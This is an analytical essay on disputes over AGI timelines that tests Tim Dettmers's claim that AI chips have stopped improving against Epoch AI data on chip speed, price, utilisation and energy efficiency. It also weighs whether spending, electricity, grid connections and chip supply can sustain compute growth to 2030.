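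Researchers in other fields report more movement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had been through such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some updating, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers amounting to "it's complicated". Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but some learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. The scholars were reporting on their own open-mindedness, so the true share who updated could be lower. Some of them had also run studies together, which people arguing about AGI in 2040 can do only for smaller questions, such as how fast a given chip runs a given model.

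*AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade or so. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that it will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a list of things they all accepted, which grew into the 11-point joint statement of November 2025. They thought AI might well beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

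This kind of agreement helps people choose cruxes by showing which ones to discard. If both sides expect AI to get top scores, the scores can't settle which side is right, because the dispute is about how well top scores reflect an AI's ability to do real work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, a 2026 paper, proposes a better test of that ability, in which AI attempts long, messy real-world tasks and people study a few of the attempts closely. The paper introduces a project called CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations.

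Part of this agreement has since weakened. All the signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". A year later, Lifland, who signed the statement, and his colleagues thought AI able to automate all white-collar work might well arrive before 2028. The definitions aren't identical, but it is hard to hold both positions. The two camps may now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find in 2025.

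Debates between two people can do better on single arguments. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi and Abram debated the question on the forum LessWrong. Abram gave about even odds that AI able to improve itself without limit would exist by 2029, while Tsvi argued against being very confident that AGI would arrive within ten years. Abram had said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Tsvi replied that it would not be a coincidence, because AI learns mostly from human data. Abram conceded that this defeated his argument as written, but then argued that laboratories had twice changed their training methods when the old ones ran into limits, and could do so again.

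Abram also described evidence that had already changed his mind. He had taken AI's need for vast amounts of text as a sign that something fundamental was missing. Then he read about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person encounters, and learned that some of these models had reached the level of GPT-2. Evidence about a crux should change people's minds in this way, though GPT-2's level is a low standard.

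He also acknowledged that his estimate, which ranged from a few years to several decades, had tended to depend on whom he had talked to last. Similarly, Rosenberg and colleagues found that for both of their groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. If people argue only with friends, their estimates may reflect little more than who those friends are.

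### Where Dettmers and Fu agree

On 22 January 2026, six weeks after Dettmers published his essay, he and Fu discussed their differences on Matt Turck's podcast. PodRocket's notes show that they took the topics in a sensible order. They first spent nearly five minutes on what AGI means. Dettmers then made his case about memory movement and diminishing returns, and Fu responded by pointing to unused capacity. Next they discussed how useful AI is and how widely people adopt it, in a section the notes label "Convergence". They spent most of the remaining half hour on agents and how to work with them.

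They largely agreed about agents. Fu said that coding agents had crossed a threshold even for writing GPU kernels, which he treats as the hardest test. Dettmers repeated the message of *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, his guide to automating one's own work, which he had published nine days earlier. Both said that the benefit depends on how people use agents. Fu compared using them to managing interns, who need clear context, tasks of a manageable size and someone to check the result. Their disagreement is therefore not about whether AI is useful today, and an optimist who responds to Dettmers by listing impressive things agents can do is arguing for a point he already accepts.

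Dettmers has also found large gains in software. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes how he took a small open model that solved about 0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and raised it to 24%. Correcting function names that the model had copied wrongly brought it to 7%, and making sure that its commands were properly closed brought it to 14%. None of these gains needed a better chip, though he would presumably call the work filling gaps. He also says in the post that he left his old field partly because research on efficiency was hitting diminishing returns, whereas Fu, who works in that field, expects large gains from it. How much efficiency work can still deliver is a much better crux for the two of them than whether AGI will ever happen.

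### How these discussions go wrong

People have started arguing about each other instead of chips, which is a bad sign because it doesn't help anyone estimate what a training run will cost in 2030. Dettmers's remarks about an echo chamber are one example. A reader commenting on Rosenberg and colleagues' summary similarly argued that people who fear AI have a motive to believe in the danger because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. An optimist can reply that experts on chips like to think chips are decisive. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, offers a kinder explanation for the lack of a middle ground, which is that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another.

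Shifting definitions are harder to spot, because both sides do it. After AI passes a test, a sceptic may say that the test never measured intelligence. An optimist whose predicted date is approaching may start using "AGI" for something weaker, or announce that AGI has arrived without defining it, as Nvidia's chief executive did. Whether someone has moved the standard depends on when they stated their conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan said in advance that top benchmark scores would not show that AI could replace software engineers, but anyone who first says so after seeing the scores has moved the standard.

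Only AGI itself could disprove the claim that AGI will never happen, so people who disagree about it can't make progress. Asking for a probability by 2040 and another by 2060 usually helps, because few people will answer zero. With Dettmers it is easier, because he also makes dated claims. He says that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that the gains from better design of whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027. People can check both claims without settling whether AGI is possible.

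## Checking whether AI chips have stopped improving

Dettmers's claim that GPUs have stopped improving rests on five premises:

1. Moving data costs more than calculating with it, and the cost rises with distance.
2. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper but help memory much less.
3. GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time), high-bandwidth memory (HBM, memory chips stacked beside the processor), a unit for moving blocks of data, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic.
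4. Those features are used up, and further changes will only trade speed against memory.
5. Better design of whole racks of chips still helps, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

He expects no further improvements except faster HBM and better packaging that makes chips cheaper. The premises need separate checks, because someone can accept the physics in the first two premises and still find that chips get better every year.

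### What it costs to move data

A processor keeps recently used data in small memories called caches. Dettmers points out that all of a chip's caches use the same technology, yet the larger ones are slower because the data has further to travel. Energy use follows the same pattern. Hennessy's slides give these figures, which go back to the engineer Mark Horowitz:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
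|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading the smallest cache | 10 |
| Reading the largest cache | 100 |
| Reading memory outside the chip | 1,300–2,600 |

One read from off-chip memory uses as much energy as about 1,200 to 2,400 16-bit multiplications. The gap is smaller on an AI chip, because HBM uses about a quarter of the energy of ordinary memory modules per access, and each access fetches several numbers. But fetching a number still uses far more energy than multiplying it, so the first premise is sound.

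Hennessy's slides also support the second premise, since they show on-chip memory falling behind logic as transistors shrink. Dettmers goes further, saying that memory now fills almost all of a chip and leaves a trivial share for arithmetic. That wasn't true of Google's second-generation TPU from 2017, where memory took up 44% of the area, only slightly more than arithmetic. Newer chips may be closer to his description.

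### When memory sets the speed

Engineers reduce the amount of data a chip has to move by using each number many times once the chip has fetched it. They call the number of operations per byte moved the arithmetic intensity. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each takes about 2*n*³ operations. The chip has to read two tables and write one, which comes to 6*n*² bytes in 16-bit format. The intensity is therefore about *n* ÷ 3, so the chip does many more operations per byte when the tables are large.

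The roofline model uses this to estimate how fast a program can run:

**achievable speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic speed and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)**

Google's TPU v2 can do 46 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 600 gigabytes a second, so a program must do about 77 operations per byte to keep it busy. TPU v7 can do 2,300 trillion operations and read 7,370 gigabytes a second, which raises the requirement to 312 operations per byte. Peak speed grew 50-fold, but bandwidth only about 12-fold. The requirement did not rise steadily. It fell from 224 for TPU v4 to 166 for v5p, when Google increased bandwidth faster than arithmetic speed. Overall, though, keeping the arithmetic circuits busy has become much harder. The table needed to do so has grown from about 230 rows on v2 to more than 900 on v7.

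Text generation has a very low intensity. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per user, so a single user gives an intensity of about 1 operation per byte. At that intensity, TPU v7 runs at 0.3% of its peak speed. It needs a batch of about 312 users to reach the peak, without counting the time spent reading the key-value cache, which stores the results of processing each user's conversation so far. Users can't share that cache, so each user added to the batch adds more data to read.

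Model designers can shrink the cache, though. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, describes how the company compressed it to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

So memory is a bottleneck, and it has become a tighter one. But memory bandwidth still rose twelvefold between 2017 and 2025, or about 37% a year, and a program limited purely by memory would run 12 times as fast on the newer chip. Dettmers treats faster HBM as a minor exception to his argument, but if his first premise is right, it is the improvement that AI needs most.

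### Speed and price since 2018

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, lists the peak speeds of AI chips by type of arithmetic. These are some of Nvidia's main data-centre chips, in trillions of operations a second:

| Chip | Year | 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 16-bit, Tensor Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 310 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 |
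| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 |
| Gain since V100 | | 5× | 21× |

The V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and HBM, so adding those features can't explain any of the 21-fold gain since then, although engineers have kept enlarging and improving them. Lower precision can't explain it either, because both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic.

Some of the gain comes from using more silicon. A Blackwell GPU joins two large chips in one package, and it costs more. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB300, the Blackwell Ultra GPU sold for large racks, at about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of the P100, the V100's predecessor, adjusted for inflation. Assuming a V100 cost at least as much as a P100, a dollar now buys at least 3.8 times as much 16-bit computing as it did in 2018, a gain of a little under 20% a year.

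For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same calculation gives a fivefold gain for up to 5.5 times the price, which may be no progress per dollar. On this measure, Dettmers's claim about 2018 is close to right. But AI developers do most of their arithmetic in the Tensor Cores, and Nvidia has designed its chips accordingly.

Price-performance growth of 20% a year would be well below the 50% that the DeepMind researchers assumed in the formula for effective compute, but it would lengthen a timeline only slightly. Effective compute would grow 9-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, so a thousandfold gain would take 3.1 years instead of 2.9.

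Recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI divided the total peak speed of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). An older Epoch analysis, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of 2.07 years for machine-learning GPUs, or about 40% a year. The two methods differ, but there is no sign of a slowdown after 2018.

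Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Someone who checked in mid-2024 would have found good evidence that GPUs had stalled.

Price-performance is an imperfect test of whether chips have reached physical limits, because prices include the seller's profit. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e has nearly six times the price-performance of an H100, partly because Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners as the TPU's price, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's large margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, price-performance would jump without any change in the chips.

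Energy efficiency avoids that problem. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measures it at a fixed 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (updated 2026) gives the same rate. Whole AI supercomputers improved slightly more slowly, by about 34% a year up to early 2025. Both rates are well above zero, though an engineer can reasonably worry that they are too slow for the growth in demand.

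### How much came from shorter numbers

Halving precision halves the bytes a chip moves per number, and makes its multipliers smaller and more energy-efficient. In Horowitz's figures, a 16-bit multiplication takes less than a third of the energy of a 32-bit one.

The fastest format on a V100 was 16-bit, at 120 trillion operations a second. On a GB300 it is 4-bit, at 15,000 trillion. This 125-fold gain combines a 21-fold gain at fixed precision with a 6-fold gain from shorter numbers. Shorter numbers therefore account for about 2.6 of the 7 doublings.

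Epoch AI tries to remove this effect from its price data by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers, so that doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise the score. The GB200 offers 76% more performance per dollar than an H100 did in 2025, and the correction works for it because its 4-bit speed is exactly four times its 16-bit speed. The GB300 has about the same 16-bit speed as the GB200 but extra 4-bit circuits, so part of its higher score still comes from low precision.

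Dettmers has good reason to say that this source of progress is nearly exhausted. Designers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice more before they reach a single bit. His own research on how precision affects finished models found that any further change either takes more memory or reduces speed.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek tried an 8-bit format that spaces its values logarithmically, and it gave better accuracy in training than the standard 8-bit formats. But converting numbers into it and back could add 50% to 100% overhead to communication, so they didn't use it. They suggest that future chips do the conversion in dedicated circuits.

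But AI developers take years to make use of a new format. The H100 could do 8-bit arithmetic in 2022, yet according to Zhao and colleagues, the first open large model trained that way was DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. In their tests on smaller models, switching from 16 to 8 bits reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%. A 2025 method does most of the training in Nvidia's 4-bit format, finishes in 16 bits, and matches the result of training in 16 bits throughout. Even if Nvidia never adds another format, developers can still at least double peak training speed with the ones they have.

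### Gains measured on a real training job

Advertised speeds can rise without helping anyone, as Dettmers complains, so timing the same job on different chips is a better test. Training DeepSeek-V3 can serve as that job, because DeepSeek published the model's design and other companies now use it as a benchmark. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and reached 385 to 432 trillion useful operations a second per chip, depending on how the operations are counted. Nvidia reports about four times that rate, 1,648 trillion per chip, with 256 GB300s.

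This is close to the test Ruth and Karim agreed on, which was whether the cost of one fixed training job falls threefold over four years. Epoch's prices and speeds imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100, so the job's chip cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.3 to 2.6.

The real improvement is probably smaller. Nvidia ran a benchmark on an eighth as many chips, and small clusters lose less time to communication. The H800 also has slower links between chips than the H100, because of US export rules. And the cost of a training run includes servers, power and time lost to faults. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) compares the two generations on cost, energy and reliability, and warns that the comparison is less simple than Nvidia suggests.

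Software accounts for part of the gain. *NVIDIA Trains 671B-Parameter MoE Model Across 8,192 GPUs*, a newsletter article, reports that speed on this benchmark rose from about 1,088 to 1,648 trillion operations per second in three months on the same generation of hardware. By those figures, the hardware with its early software was about 2.5 to 2.8 times as fast as DeepSeek's system, and later tuning increased the speed by another 51%.

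Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has a peak 8-bit speed about 3.3 times that of a GB200, based on figures from Nvidia's 2025 announcement. Some of this gain comes from moving the communication circuits onto separate small chips, which frees space for arithmetic. Real jobs will speed up by less than that, but Dettmers's claim that Blackwell was essentially the last big step would be right only if they sped up by almost nothing.

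Dettmers's deadline for rack-level gains is harder to judge. DeepSeek-V3 contains many sub-networks called experts, spread over many chips, and each token travels to several of them and back in most of the model's 61 layers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with ordinary network links of 50 gigabytes a second, this traffic alone takes about 15 milliseconds per token, which limits a user to 67 tokens a second. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which joins 72 GPUs with links of 900 gigabytes a second, would raise the limit to about 1,200. They stress that this figure is theoretical. Still, it shows how much a redesigned rack can increase speed, and why Dettmers doubts that designers can find a similar gain every year.

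Such gains showed no sign of ending by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Faster memory and better software may have contributed as much as rack design.

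### Idle chips

Fu replies that large training runs reach about 20% utilisation. Together AI's summary gives DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 as examples, and reports that utilisation during inference is often below 10%.

We can check the utilisation figure for DeepSeek-V3. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which have a 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion FLOP a second. The chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so utilisation was about 35%.

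More careful counts come out slightly higher. Baobao Algorithm Notes added up the operations layer by layer in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* and got 36–37%. Zhao and colleagues report 43.7%, or 38.9% when they leave out comparisons between each token and the tokens after it, which the model doesn't need.

All these estimates use the 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the H800 is twice as fast. Against the 8-bit peak, DeepSeek's own figures become 19% and 22%, and Fu's 20% probably comes from a similar calculation. Likewise, Nvidia's record run reached 1,648 trillion operations a second, which is 66% of the GB300's 16-bit peak, 33% of its 8-bit peak and 11% of its 4-bit peak. Either peak is a valid baseline for DeepSeek, but someone who uses the 8-bit peak has already counted the benefit of 8-bit arithmetic as part of the unused capacity and can't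 add it again.

If we accept 20%, perfect software would give a one-off fivefold gain, equal to 0.7 years of growth when effective compute grows tenfold a year. If algorithms were the only remaining source of growth, the same gain would equal about a year and a half of growth.

Software can't use all of a chip's computing capacity either, because engineers can reduce the communication between chips but not eliminate it. In each training step of about 20 seconds, DeepSeek's chips spent about 2 seconds idle while they waited for work from other chips. DeepSeek also set aside up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques*, from the chip-rental company Lambda, reports that most large training runs reach 35–45% of peak computing speed and that Lambda's engineers got above 60% on Blackwell chips. If 60% is a realistic ceiling and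 DeepSeek was at 39%, the remaining gain from software is about 1.5-fold, or two months of progress at the tenfold rate.

Inference seems to offer more, since a chip at 5% utilisation has a theoretical twentyfold gain left. But according to the roofline model, many of the chip's arithmetic units are idle because memory can't supply them with data fast enough, and a better kernel can't make the memory faster. Fu and Dettmers disagree mainly about this idle capacity, which Fu sees as room for improvement and Dettmers would say is mostly unusable.

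However, software can use some of the idle arithmetic capacity to generate text faster. DeepSeek-V3 has a small extra module that guesses the token after next, and the main model checks the guess while it does its normal work. According to Zhao and colleagues, 80% to 90% of the guesses are right, which makes text generation about 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek-V3's compressed key-value cache also helps by reducing the data that the chip has to read. Epoch's figures on agents suggest that improvements of this kind are still accumulating, so Fu has the better evidence for inference. For training, his 20% overstates what developers can gain.

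### Models trained on older chips

Fu's other point, that finished models lag behind the newest hardware, was true when he wrote in December 2025. DeepSeek-V3 came out at the end of 2024 and used a chip design from 2022. By Epoch AI's count, Blackwell GPUs accounted for about four fifths of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Buyers need time to install them before a long training run can begin.

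The delay seems to be between one and two years. It weakens Dettmers's argument that the unimpressive scaling results of 2025 were a sign of a plateau, because those results didn't yet reflect what Blackwell would add. But if chips stopped improving tomorrow, models would keep benefiting from past improvements for only a year or two.

### Ways around the memory limit

Reading a large on-chip cache takes 100 picojoules, and reading memory outside the chip takes at least 1,300, so moving memory closer could save a lot of energy. HBM, which is standard in AI hardware, already does this by stacking memory chips beside the processor. The next step is to stack memory directly on top of the processor, which Zhao and colleagues recommend for very fast inference, but this technology is much less mature. Hennessy's slides list cooling, the density of connections, reliability and manufacturing yield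 as problems. Cooling is an obvious problem because the processor produces most of the heat and would sit underneath the memory.

Over longer distances, light can carry data between chips using less energy than copper wires. Google has used optical switches to connect its chips since TPU v4, so that part of the technology works at scale. Putting the optical parts in the same package as the chip would help more, but Zhao and colleagues describe this as a direction for future networks. Optical links don't improve data transfer between a processor and its own memory.

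Another approach is to make one processor from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting it into chips, so data rarely has to leave the silicon. The start-up Cerebras sells such processors, which came up when Dettmers and Fu discussed alternatives to Nvidia on the podcast, according to PodRocket. Epoch's price data doesn't include them, so it can't show whether they are better value than GPUs.

Designers can also build different chips for different parts of the work. A model can process all the tokens of a user's prompt at once, which gives a high arithmetic intensity, but it has to generate the answer one token at a time. In 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for processing prompts that uses cheaper, slower memory instead of HBM. Depending on how one estimates its speed, a rack that includes these chips could offer about four to five times as much training computation per dollar as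 one would expect from the move to a newer manufacturing process. That assumes developers can train in 4 bits and keep the extra chips busy, and nobody had shown either for a very large model when Nvidia announced the chip.

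## Checking how much more computing can be built

Even if chips stopped improving, AI companies could buy more of them. Dettmers thinks this can't go on for long, because "linear progress needs exponential resources". We can check this by working out how fast spending grows, and how long companies can afford it and suppliers can deliver enough chips.

### What each further step costs

A typical scaling law has the form

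**reducible error = *a* ÷ compute^*k***

where *a* and *k* are constants, and the reducible error is the part of a model's prediction error that more training can remove. In the scaling laws used in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from August 2024, this error falls roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters. Developers who follow these laws increase the training data in step with the parameters, so a model twice as large takes four times the compute. The error therefore falls with the sixth root of compute (*k* = 1/6), and halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much.

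The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, which makes 64-fold in three years. This is what happens to the bill if that continues:

| Times the error has halved | Years | Compute | Bill if chips give 1.5 times better value each year | Bill if chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64× | 19× | 64× |
| 2 | 6 | 4,096× | 360× | 4,096× |
| 3 | 9 | 262,144× | 6,800× | 262,144× |

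If we count each halving of the error as one step of progress, then progress is linear while the resources needed grow exponentially, as Dettmers says. Better algorithms would lower every figure. Halving the error could also mean a large or a small gain in what the model can do.

He is wrong, though, that improving GPUs used to cancel out the growth in computing and leave developers with "roughly linear costs". Costs were already growing exponentially, because better chips covered only part of that growth. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost doubled every 13 months. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise attributes the growth in training compute mainly to companies buying more chips.

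Without better chips, the cost would have had to double every nine months too. It would then have risen tenfold in 30 months instead of 43. So if chips stop improving, spending reaches any limit about a year sooner for each tenfold rise in cost, but the limit exists even if chips keep improving.

### How long spending can keep growing

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the four largest US buyers of data-centre equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, close to the $725 billion they planned in the spring. That plan was 77% more than they spent in 2025.

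If the four companies' total spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, $4 trillion in 2029 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. All the world's workers together earn about $60 trillion a year, according to Epoch's study. The four companies would spend about an eighth of that amount in 2030, and more than all of it by 2034. Growth at this rate has to end by the early 2030s, and probably before 2030 unless AI is already doing a large share of paid work.

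Analysts expect growth in capital spending to slow a little in 2027. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend over $1.5 trillion, 60% more than in 2026. It had earlier forecast a 50% increase. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

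The next table starts from $725 billion in 2026 and shows, under different assumptions, how much new computing the four companies could buy in 2030 compared with 2026.

| Growth in spending after 2026 | Spending in 2030 | New computing, chips 1.5 times better value each year | New computing, chips frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.7 trillion | 5× | 1× |
| 60% in 2027, then 20% a year | $2.0 trillion | 14× | 2.8× |
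| 60% a year | $4.8 trillion | 33× | 6.6× |
| 77% a year | $7.1 trillion | 50× | 9.8× |

Epoch AI finds that the computing power companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Four more years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply the amount added each quarter by 39. If chips stopped improving, even the highest spending in the table would produce much less growth than that.

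The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. For the four buyers above combined, spending did exceed cash flow. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian report based on the Financial Times, says that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion, so the four were about $27 billion short.

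Investors reacted badly, and the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion. But Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, and the company says it can't meet all the demand for its data centres. Investors could keep funding the deficits for years if revenue grows like that. They could also stop within months, which was much less of a risk when the money came from profits.

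聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, a Taiwanese press report, says that Alphabet expects its capital spending to be clearly higher in 2027, while Oracle expects its own to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

An AI laboratory can grow faster than the whole industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Anthropic now spends almost $40 billion a year on computing, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach about $640 billion in two years, nearly as much as the four big buyers are spending in 2026. Two years later it would be about $10 trillion, more than the four would spend even if their spending grew 77% a year. So Anthropic's spending will almost certainly stop growing this fast before 2030.

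### Epoch's forecast and what companies have built

Epoch's 2024 study asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The researchers estimated the largest run that each of several limits would allow:

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
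| Electricity at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The estimate for data has the widest range because nobody knew how much video, or text written by other models, would help. Data isn't a hardware limit, but more hardware can ease it. Epoch estimated that generating good synthetic data for a training run would take about as much compute as the run itself.

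In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected in 2025 that the study showed only technical feasibility and gave no evidence that developers would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. The spending figures for 2026 largely answer that objection, though the money is spread across many sites and uses rather than concentrated on one training run.

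So far, training runs have grown roughly as forecast. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and fourfold yearly growth would have raised that to about 5 × 10²⁶ by spring 2026. The largest known run in Epoch's more recent figures, for xAI's Grok 4, used about that much. Most of these figures are estimates by outsiders, so the true record may be higher.

Data centres have also grown quickly. Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. The largest site had about 80,000 in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and the record has doubled roughly every seven months. However, the sites that Epoch then expected to set future records imply slower growth, from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, or a doubling about every ten months. Companies may yet announce larger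 sites, but a big data centre takes about two years to build, so there is little time left to add any before 2028.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Even if the largest site doubled only every ten months after January 2028, it would reach that size in early 2030. Epoch also assumed that one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. It had over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in early 2028.

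Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published a year later in September 2025, similarly argues that growth will probably continue to 2030. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Electricity and grid connections

In its 2024 study, Epoch expected electricity to run short first. It based its estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a power demand of 27 megawatts. The training run it forecast for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computing. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would further double efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. With these changes, power demand would rise only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts.

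If chips stopped getting more efficient, as Dettmers expects, the same run would need over 20 gigawatts. That is still within the 2–45 gigawatts that Epoch thought one company could gather across the United States, but no single campus could supply it.

Later estimates are similar. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch calculated in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if trends continued, and again named power as the likely constraint. Epoch's joint study with the Electric Power Research Institute, summarised by Longterm Wiki, estimates 4–16 gigawatts for the largest training runs. The largest site in Epoch's spring 2026 figures had about 1.1 gigawatts.

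The *International AI Safety Report*, however, concluded that energy would probably not stop compute from growing at its current rate before 2030. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a researcher at the AI Futures Project, gives the main economic reason. Power generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so a company could pay double for power to get its expensive chips running sooner.

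Money can't always buy speed, however. Epoch gives these typical times in the United States:

- about ten years for a new transmission line
- five years in the queue to connect a new power plant to the grid
- up to two years for a large transformer
- under two years to build a gas or solar plant

One way around the grid is to build gas turbines beside the data centre, and some of the largest sites already generate their own power. But the three main turbine makers expect to sell only about 100 gigawatts of turbines over five years, and data centres aren't their only customers. The makers are wary of expanding because they did so for a boom in the early 2000s and demand then collapsed. Construction workers may be scarce too. Over 5,000 people are building one 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas, and at that rate 100 gigawatts would require more than 400,000.

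Existing grids have some spare capacity. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* cites a Duke study which found that 76 gigawatts would become available if data centres cut their power use for about 22 hours a year, when demand is highest.

Politics can hold up a project even when the equipment is ready. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. In September Abbott also halted their environmental permits. The permits had resumed by mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause was over. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and state regulators will discuss them a week later. The delay could grow because the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate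 moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The Texas queue also shows why planned capacity is a poor guide to what companies will build. In August it held requests for over 474 gigawatts, while the state's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. ERCOT sorted the projects in September, conditionally placing 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluding 302 gigawatts from the first group study. Even 66 gigawatts would be several times what Epoch's 2030 training run needs.

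### Memory, packaging and chip factories

In 2024, Epoch identified HBM and the advanced packaging that joins it to a processor as two bottlenecks in chip production. Manufacturers had almost sold out of HBM until 2026. One analyst firm expected HBM production to grow 45% a year to 2028, while SK Hynix, the leading maker, expected demand to grow 60% a year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned faster growth in packaging, more than doubling its capacity during 2024 and then adding 60% a year through 2026.

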